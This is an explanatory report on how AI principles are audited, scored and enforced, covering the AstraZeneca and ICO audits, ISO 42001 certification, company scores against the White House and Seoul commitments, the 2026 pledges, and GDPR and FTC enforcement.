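A lender can learn from testing its review process with a model built to fail, but the reviewers and testers all work for the lender. Its board, regulator or customers may want an opinion from someone with no stake in the launch. An auditor can give one, but needs much more than the principle "AI should be fair" to do so.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs criteria, such as the lender's requirement to compare groups before every release, with a minimum approval ratio of 0.80. Without criteria, the auditor has to invent a test, and the lender can dispute that test if the result is bad.

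Auditors then need evidence, such as signed test results, release dates and a record of which model version each result belongs to. They also need access to the model, the applicants' data and the engineers, because otherwise they see only the documents the lender chooses to show them. They should be independent too, because independence makes an evaluation more objective, according to Mökander, Schuett and colleagues in *Auditing LLMs*. A firm that designed the lender's fairness test, for example, has a reason to find it adequate. Someone with authority over the loan model has to answer each finding by a set date, or the lender can accept the report without acting on it.

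Audits of AI can examine three different things:

| Type of audit | Question at the lender | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the release gate exist, and do teams use it? | Policies, interviews, sample records | A model that passed a badly chosen test |
| System | Does the loan model meet the 0.80 threshold? | The model, its data and its outputs | What staff do with the model's scores |
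| Outcomes | Who got loans, and what happened to them? | Lending decisions, complaints, repayments | Which part of the process caused a problem |

The lender could pass a governance audit and a system audit and still treat people unfairly. For example, branch staff might overrule the model's refusals more often for applicants in group A. Governance auditors would find a working gate, and system auditors would find a model within its threshold. Only the lending records would show the difference in how staff treated refused applicants.

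### AstraZeneca's 14-week audit

AstraZeneca published its AI principles in November 2020 and was audited against them in the last quarter of 2021. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the company for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, including some where the auditors questioned staff, and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca's internal audit function co-ordinated the audit, and a large professional services firm carried it out. The firm looked at AstraZeneca's overall governance and then in depth at selected projects that developed or used AI. It relied on interviews and documents and did not test any model, code or dataset. One participant, who had expected something more technical, said "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

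The company had to settle several questions before anyone could audit it. It first broke its principles into more specific statements, such as a commitment to try to use "robust, inclusive datasets". Staff then disagreed about which systems the principles covered. The internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods that had worked for years. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistics.

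AstraZeneca avoided arguments about which systems were in scope by listing examples, much as reviewers of New Zealand's Algorithm Charter recommended. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis is out of scope, but an automated test that sorts patients into groups for a clinical trial is in scope because its result affects people. The company also rated systems in scope as low, medium or high risk.

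AstraZeneca did not have an inventory of its AI systems, though, and a list of examples cannot replace one. The auditors therefore depended on the business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, four of which skipped a required test. Auditors who choose eight at random have a 61% chance of including at least one of the four, or 88% if they choose 16. If managers choose the eight, the chance could be close to zero even if nobody is hiding anything, because people tend to put forward projects they are proud of.

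Bought-in systems were also hard to audit. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee said the company had no access to the data and referred them to the external partner. Mökander and Floridi point out that if bought-in systems are examined less strictly than in-house ones, a company may outsource its most sensitive projects.

The audit took about 2,000 person-hours, a little more than one person's working year, though the researchers call it relatively light-touch. Most of the effort came before the audit, when AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing the principles and another year embedding them. About four full-time staff drove that work during 2020 and 2021.

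Much of the change that Mökander and Floridi observed happened before the auditors reported. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because an audit was coming, and business areas set up procedures to have something to show. Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparations took. One had to remind the team that the point was "to do the right thing", not to pass the audit. Such preparation is part of what critics mean by box-ticking, but some of the procedures may well have outlasted the audit.

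The study can't show whether any AI system became safer or fairer, because the researchers described the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered. That may have softened the account, although it includes some embarrassing details, such as the missing inventory and the parts of the company that still had not heard of the compliance document during the audit.

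### What clients buy

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people who worked on AI ethics audits at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five audited themselves. Ten did governance audits, five audited particular algorithms, four did both, and four sold software for testing AI.

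Most interviewees said that clients were responding to regulation. They mentioned the EU's AI Act far more than any other law, although it was still a draft when the interviews took place in 2022. Reputation was the next most common motive, often after public criticism. One auditor did not expect companies to "feel the heat" from the AI Act "for several years", because many had done little about the GDPR years after it passed.

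Regulation also influenced what the auditors examined. They concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which fit technical risk management, and gave much less attention to other principles. A company that promises in its charter to promote human wellbeing could therefore commission an audit and learn nothing about whether it keeps that promise. Auditors also rarely spoke to members of the public or to the groups most likely to be harmed.

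External auditors had little independence. Many also did consulting and hoped for further work from the same client, and some built models to improve the client's results on bias. Clients generally decided which thresholds to use. The lender, for example, could decide that 0.75 was enough after its auditor reported a ratio of 0.76. Many interviewees doubted that their work was "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues agree that most external work did not yet meet the usual criteria of independence, understanding of the client's controls and open reporting, but they regard this as an early stage rather than a failure.

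Almost every audit produced a technical report, nearly always for the client alone. Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some were intrigued to be asked for one. Some audits did lead to changes. One external auditor described removing 20 features from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The interviews cannot show how common such changes were, because auditors have a commercial reason to mention their successes and only 34 of the 100 people contacted took part. Practice may have improved since the AI Act became law.

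### The Information Commissioner's audits

A regulator doesn't depend on the companies it audits for future contracts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies took part voluntarily. Their tools searched for candidates, scored CVs, or assessed people through games and interviews.

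The ICO had better criteria than most private auditors. Data protection law has its own principles, such as fairness and transparency, but it also contains specific duties, and the ICO publishes detailed guidance on them. Its auditors examined the same ten areas at every company by reading policies and design documents and interviewing staff.

According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. Their findings included:

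- Some tools had search functions that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
- Several providers guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO found the guesses too inaccurate for this purpose, and candidates often did not know about them.
- One provider had launched a tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on its being "at least better than random".
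- One company promised to keep candidates' profiles for a year but restarted the clock at every update, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3%, about nine, in part. But accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. The ICO went back to certain companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its advice, which doesn't mean they had finished. The companies also knew that the ICO could fine them for breaking the law, and those that volunteered were probably more willing to change than those that didn't. The audits are therefore good evidence that an auditor with legal criteria can get companies to respond, but weaker evidence of what one could achieve with a voluntary charter.

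The ICO next spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, which it stresses was "not an audit or investigation". It concluded that many employers were probably letting software reject candidates without meaningful human involvement. Many of them believed that a person was making the decision, so they had not put in place the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair. The ICO's overall conclusion, as in 2024, was that there was more work to do.

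This shows that an employer can still misuse a corrected tool in many ways. It does not show that the 2024 audits failed, because the ICO looked at the tools' developers then and at their users this time. Neither exercise audited outcomes, and the later one explicitly excluded them, so they cannot show how many candidates unfairly lost a job.

The ICO has continued to press AI developers, and ten have changed their data practices, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that data protection authorities across Europe have chosen automated recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027.

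### A test from outside

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, by posing as both employer and applicant. It set up ten identical job adverts and ten test candidates with the same CV, and entered one candidate for each job. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and that on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Both also preferred generic CVs written by ChatGPT to human-written ones, although the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

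Ten applications are too few to estimate how much the scores usually vary, but two different scores for the same CV are enough to show that they vary. Manatal also described its AI features as in beta, meaning still under test. Even so, the group found a serious fault without the vendors' help, and auditors who only read policies and interviewed staff could easily have missed it. The group could not see why the scores varied or how much real employers relied on them.

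### What a certificate covers

Companies that want something to show customers can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the technical standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. According to EVS, Estonia's standards body, it applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires them to have a management system that includes a policy, assessments of risk and impact, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. A diagram by the consultancy KPMG shows that certifiers usually audit the documents, then their implementation, and return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years.

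A certificate shows that an organisation's management system met the standard at the time of the audit, within a stated scope. It results mainly from a governance audit. The standard doesn't set a minimum approval ratio for loans, so the lender could hold a certificate and use a model with a ratio of 0.76. The holder also proposes the scope. Amazon's cloud business is certified for four services, Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (2026), so customers of its other AI services can't rely on that certificate.

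The November 2025 surveillance audit of those four services produced no findings. Auditors also found nothing to correct at Dynascale, a technology group that is probably the first certified organisation on the Isle of Man, according to iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). A clean result may mean that a company manages AI well, that its scope was narrow or that the auditor was lenient, and outsiders usually see too little of the audit to know which. ISO (2025) published specific requirements for certifiers in July 2025, 19 months after the standard, so the earliest certificates predate them.

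Both very large and small companies have adopted the standard, but the total is less certain. In October 2026 the Malaysian technology company Aventra announced that it was among fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. Its press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), gives no source for the figure, and a vendor has an interest in making its certification look rare.

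Aventra also claims its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" reviews of new vendors, which can take months. This is the clearest way certification could turn into box-ticking. A bank doing its own review would check whether a particular product suits a particular use, which the certificate does not establish. British financial firms already rely heavily on suppliers' assurances about AI they do not understand well, and a certificate could make that reliance easier to justify.

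Singapore's AI Verify tests the AI system more directly. The government launched it in 2022 as a testing framework with its own software, which became open source in 2023. The software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and a set of process checks covers eleven principles in all. The framework produces a report without a certificate or pass mark, and its developers do not guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. A company can run the whole exercise itself, but that is a self-assessment rather than an audit. The first version suited conventional prediction models better than chatbots, so a separate toolkit for language models followed in 2024. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which served as outside examiners. More than 50 companies had shown interest in the original pilot, but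 the number using the software is unknown because anyone can download it.

### When an audit changes a system

Some audits turn into box-ticking. Private auditors have written reports that only the client saw, and certificate holders have offered their certificates as a reason to skip further checks. But companies audited by the ICO agreed to change how they collected data and tested for bias, even though its auditors also worked mostly from documents and interviews. Who sees an audit's results and how they are used therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the auditors test the model.

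| | More likely to change a system | More likely to end as a report |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Someone outside the product team fixes them in advance | The client chooses the threshold after seeing the result |
| Sample | The auditor picks from a complete list of systems | Managers nominate projects |
| Evidence | Includes tests of the system or records of its use | Consists of policies and interviews |
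| Response | A named executive answers each finding by a set date | The report goes to the team that ordered it |
| Follow-up | The auditor returns to check the same findings | The next audit has a different scope |

These contrasts come from a handful of cases, not from a comparison of similar companies with different kinds of audit. The ICO is well placed to make such a comparison. It could check whether the providers it audited in 2024 still guess people's ethnicity from their names, and whether similar providers it did not audit are as likely to have stopped.

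### Why the paperwork matters

Defenders of governance audits argue that nobody can find faults in a process that leaves no record. The ICO could identify the company that kept profiles indefinitely because the company had published a promise to delete them after a year. Without that promise, the auditors would have had to argue about how long was too long. The people Schiff and colleagues interviewed often couldn't begin a proper audit because clients did not know where their data was or which models used it. They spent much of their time persuading clients to build basic documentation, and one said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits".

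A governance audit also needs less access to confidential code and data than a system audit, and it covers the procedures that will shape future models. A test of one model can quickly go out of date. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients had stopped using several systems before anyone could audit them again.

This is a good argument for keeping records only if somebody uses them to look for faults. An auditor at the lender could take one approved model and rerun its fairness test on the data listed in the record. If the lender recorded a ratio of 0.82 and the rerun gives 0.76, then somebody made a mistake, changed the model after the test or wrote down a number the test never produced. Without the record, the auditor could tell that the model fails today but not that the release gate had also failed.

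## Scoring companies against their public promises

An auditor with access to the lender's records can rerun a fairness test and compare the results. Journalists, campaigners and academics rarely have that access, but they can compare what a company promised with what it has published. The most thorough comparison of this kind so far covers the promises that 16 AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards.

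### How outside scoring works

A scorer begins by splitting the promise into actions that a company either has or hasn't taken. If a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, the scorer might ask whether it runs tests itself, whether it also brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover every danger it listed. The scorer then decides what counts as evidence, such as whether to accept an executive's remark in an interview or only a published test report. Deciding this before looking at any company is safer, because scorers may otherwise accept weaker evidence from companies they like.

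Two people then independently search the public sources and score each action. If they often disagree about an action, the question is probably too vague. Finally, the scorer sends each company its draft score and gives it a few weeks to point out documents that the search missed. A careful scorer accepts only documents that were public by a cut-off date, so that a company can't raise its score by publishing a new page after seeing the draft. Company review tends to raise scores, because companies will dispute a zero but have no reason to report a point they didn't deserve.

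### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They collected the main documents by hand, used an AI search tool to find more, and checked each link it returned. Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each score.

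The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and test results | 64% |
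| Research risks to society and protect people from them | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, internally and with outside experts | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate people about it | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting them, but 23% is consistent with the overall average of 53%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in one part of the paper and all three in another. The overall average includes those three points. Weight security has the lowest score whichever figure is used.

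The highest score is misleading because eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce audio or images, yet Wang and colleagues gave them full credit for marking such content. Without those 32 automatic points, the companies met 50% of the indicators that applied to them. The eight that made such models still averaged about 84% on this commitment, mostly because they followed a shared industry standard for labelling content.

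The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to full agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 decisions, about seven per company, by discussion. OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic, which means very little when so many decisions were debatable, but its 21-indicator lead over Apple is too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

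The White House collected the companies' promises without creating any way to monitor whether they were kept or to tell the public, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. Outside researchers produced a full assessment about two years after the first companies signed.

### What counts as protecting children?

The seventh commitment shows how much the wording affected the scores. One sentence commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's products, to advancing AI safety research and privacy, and to protecting children. Wang and colleagues made each an indicator and then had to decide what would satisfy it.

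The commitment to protect children doesn't specify whether a company should, for example, stop its model from generating sexual images of them or monitor how young children use its chatbot. The researchers gave a company the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if its other conduct made children less safe. Meta earned it by working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eleven of the 16 companies got the point.

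To score on trust and safety teams, a company had to name its team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Adobe described its AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence that its trust and safety staff had any power, so it scored zero. Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies suggest that such teams often lack authority, so some of these zeros may be accurate.

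Both indicators come from the same sentence, so at least part of the gap between eleven companies and two must come from the criteria. Other scorers could reasonably have produced a different ranking by demanding more for children and less for trust and safety. They would have had little to disagree about if each company had promised to publish, by a set date, the size of its trust and safety team and the names of the people who can overrule it.

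The scope of the commitments also made scoring harder. The July 2023 version covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. A company that signed in July and then released only weaker models could argue that it had no obligations. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model at the end of 2024.

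### Failing to act and failing to disclose

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Adobe, for instance, said that it tested its Firefly image generator internally but didn't say for which risks, so it scored zero on internal testing.

The commitment on public reporting is the exception, because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon described its testing methods but not the results. Failing to publish this information comes close to breaking a promise, although some companies could reply that their models fell outside the commitment's scope.

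Secrecy about how model weights are protected is easier to justify, since a detailed account could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

Companies had no chance to reply before publication, and a reply stage would have caught some false zeros. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier assessment that did contact companies, a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Melissa Heikkilä. She contacted the first seven signatories and heard back from six. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two assessments broadly agree, which suggests that the low scores are not only a result of companies' silence.

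Companies' own accounts can be too generous. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment concerned information beyond what is already public. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for people who find security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI. Wang and colleagues prefer Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment next to the action the company says it took. The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework collects companies' answers in a common format, but neither includes an independent check.

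### Did the promises change anything?

A high score shows that a company does what it promised, but it may have been doing so before it signed. When the first seven companies made their pledges, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that the companies might already be doing most of what they had pledged.

The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off date, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They think the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that invest heavily in safety may be more likely to join such a group, sign early and score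 well, without any of these causing the others.

The study has no baseline either. The researchers asked their search tool what each company had done since the start of 2023, so companies could earn points for work they did in the six months before the first pledge. A stronger test would apply the same 30 indicators to archived web pages from June 2023, and to developers that never signed, such as the French company Mistral AI.

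Scoring companies without this test can still be useful. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on an index that has rated technology companies' respect for users' rights since 2015. Kogen examined the 2018 edition and found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. A score can therefore put pressure on a company even if it can't show why the company behaves as it does.

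### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several had also signed the White House commitments, but the new signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. All 16 promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework explaining how they would manage severe risks, in time for the next summit in Paris in February 2025.

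This promise was much easier to score than "protecting children", because a framework is either public or not. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the 16 Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Others may have published since, but a newer count would be weaker evidence of Seoul's effect, because some laws now require large developers to publish frameworks.

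The timing of the frameworks is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before the summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused those. But most of the other seven frameworks appeared in February 2025, the month of the commitments' deadline. Companies that had never published a framework are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks by coincidence.

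The commitments therefore probably led several companies to write a document, which is much less than changing how they release models. Each company decides which risks would be unacceptable, just as teams at Microsoft set their own limits on unequal outcomes. A company could set a threshold that none of its models will reach and still get the point for publishing. A simple count also doesn't reflect whether a company later weakens its framework.

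### The newest promises

A White House meeting between the US government and leading AI companies in August 2026 produced a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the framework. Outsiders therefore can't score companies against it.

The next agreement was more open. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), give the staff who oversee this enough power, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent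 board committee review progress.

In early December the companies agreed dates for these steps, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

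These promises are far more precise than those of 2023, and a government body now tracks them. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the body (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). But the government announced no way to enforce the commitments, and President Trump called them "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, also describes the new dates as binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. Stan's description of the pledges as voluntary seems more accurate.

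A company keeps the auditing promise by hiring an auditor, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline. The listed steps also don't include publishing the findings. Private audits of AI ethics have often ended as reports that only the client reads, and this could easily happen again.

The Dumfries House Principles are much closer to a traditional principles document. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

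Some of the ten principles are beliefs that no company could breach, for example that "AI is an essential engine of human progress" or that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Others are broad aims, such as making AI safe, honest and transparent by design. The notes under each heading are more useful. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), they include the idea that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about them, such as one on their medical care or schooling. A scorer could test whether a hospital offers such an appeal. But the hospital would have to provide it, while the companies that helped to draft the principles mostly sell the technology, so it is unclear whose score should drop if there is no appeal.

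It is also unclear whether any company has signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies as participants who contributed to the text. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report that no firm formally signed.

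The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees that as a strength. He told reporters that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Thesis9 suggests that campaigners, journalists and regulators could quote the principles at a company that later removes every way to appeal to a human. This is plausible, but a company that never signed can say it only attended the meetings.

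| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest action | Reward people who report flaws | Publish a safety framework | Hire an external auditor | Allow appeals to a human |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |
| Who promised | 16 companies | 16 companies | 6 companies | Disputed |
| Outside check | None | None | An auditor whom the company hires | None |
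| Announced penalty | None | None | None | None |

It is too early to judge what either 2026 text has changed, because the Dumfries House Principles are only days old and the first deadlines of the Joint Commitment have not passed. In January a scorer can check whether each of the six companies has named an auditor and announced a roadmap. Forming a safety team will be weaker evidence of change, because Google and others already had staff who reviewed models before release. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment, so they could serve as a comparison if someone records now which of these steps each of the eight companies has already taken.

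## How principles become enforceable

The White House announced no penalty for companies that break the Joint Commitment, but a principle can still become legally enforceable. Legislators can write it into law and attach fines. A consumer regulator can treat a company's broken public promise as a false statement to customers. A state can require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, and a customer can make the principle a term of a contract.

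### Principles that are themselves law

Article 5 of the GDPR lists seven principles that are about as broad as those in an AI charter. The first requires organisations to handle personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The others limit what organisations may use data for, how much they may collect and how long they may keep it, and require accuracy, security and accountability. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these principles.

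The law firm CMS keeps a database of published GDPR fines. *Numbers and Figures* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with complete details up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. CMS assigns each fine one main ground. Breach of the general principles is the second most common ground, just behind the lack of a legal basis for using the data, and has the highest average fine. Four of the ten largest fines are in this group: two against Meta (€405 million and €390 million), one against TikTok (€345 million) and one against Uber (€290 million). Together they total €1.43 billion, 23% of the value of all the fines.

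A decision can cite several articles, but CMS picks one ground, so these figures do not show how many fines cite Article 5. The Uber fine, for example, concerned the transfer of drivers' data to the United States, for which the GDPR has detailed rules. A count of citations exists only for the early years. *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) examined 154 enforcement cases and found that Article 5 and Article 6, which lists the lawful grounds for using data, made up 87% of the 252 references to individual articles.

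The *Executive Summary* of CMS's 2025 report calls Article 5 of the GDPR a "catch-all provision" that may be hard to grasp, because its principles cover everything that later articles set out in detail. That overlap probably makes the principles easier to enforce. A regulator that accuses a company of a lack of transparency can also cite Articles 12 and 13, which govern what the company must tell people and how. A transparency principle in an AI charter has no such detailed rules behind it unless the company writes them.

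Fines are still unusual. The campaign group noyb calculated from official statistics that about 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities end in a fine (*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, 2025). Many cases are individual complaints, some of them minor or unfounded, so a company that commits a serious breach is probably more likely to be fined than that figure suggests. Companies also challenge large fines in court. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine and sent the case back to the regulator (CMS, *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026*, 2026).

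### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it offered to lift the ban if OpenAI completed a list of measures by the end of the month. The measures covered transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023).

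Within weeks, OpenAI offered everyone an online form to opt out of having their data processed, expanded its privacy policy and made the policy available before sign-up (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). It made these changes across Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age verification system among the changes.

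This is some of the best evidence that any AI principle has caused a company to change. The regulator had written down what it wanted, and OpenAI, which could not serve a national market until it acted, did much of it almost at once. OpenAI might have improved its privacy notice eventually, but it was unlikely to do so that month without the regulator's demands.

In November 2024, 19 months after the ban, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, but the fine achieved much less than the ban had. The Garante accused the company of failing to report the breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people inadequate information and lacking a way to verify users' ages. It also accused OpenAI of not running a public information campaign, one of the measures it had ordered in 2023. The Garante cited Article 5 in its findings on legal basis and transparency.

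The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the order against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, on 18 March 2026 without examining any of the findings. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. The judgment left the allegations open, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up (*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*, 2026).

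Counting only fines that survive in court would miss the effect of this ban, which changed a product with a huge number of users. The Irish regulator has had similar results without fines. Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after the regulator intervened. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. X agreed to stop using such posts to train its Grok chatbot after the regulator went to court.

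The Garante has also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for breaches that included Article 5. It ordered the company to make its data processing comply with the rules, according to the EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board that co-ordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Luka's appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine in its *AI* (2025).

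### When a promise becomes evidence of deception

The United States has no economy-wide equivalent of Article 5, but it has a broad ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Most states have similar laws. A company that had no duty to publish AI principles can therefore face legal action if the principles it publishes mislead customers.

Under its policy statement, the FTC (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material.

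Suppose the bank's website promises that "we tell every customer when they are talking to a machine", and the product team then removes the notice from the chat assistant. A reasonable customer would believe the promise, and because it is an express claim, the FTC wouldn't have to start by proving that it mattered to customers. Microsoft's five words on transparency would be much harder to use in such a case, because they state only an aim.

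Vague wording is not a complete defence. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it judges a claim by the overall impression the advertising gives. In a 1970s case, a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the words literally. The Commission replied that, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase made people more likely to believe the antenna was superior.

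The FTC has used this law against AI companies fairly often. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases since 2024 over false or unsupported claims about AI. In the latest, three marketing companies sold a tool that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleges that the tool did not exist and that the companies were reselling email lists. The companies agreed to proposed orders that would require them to pay a total of $930,000.

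According to the FTC, Workado overstated how accurate its software for detecting AI-written text was for average users, and had trained the model almost entirely on academic writing. Under the FTC's final order, the company may claim accuracy only if it has reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, tell affected customers about the settlement and send the FTC annual reports for four years (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). These requirements are close to controls, since Workado now needs a test result before it can advertise the product's accuracy, which is more than many AI charters achieve.

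The sums collected are often small. Air AI, a start-up accused of misleading small businesses about their likely earnings, accepted an $18 million judgment, but it and its operators will pay only $50,000 because they could not pay it all, CFO Dive reports. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

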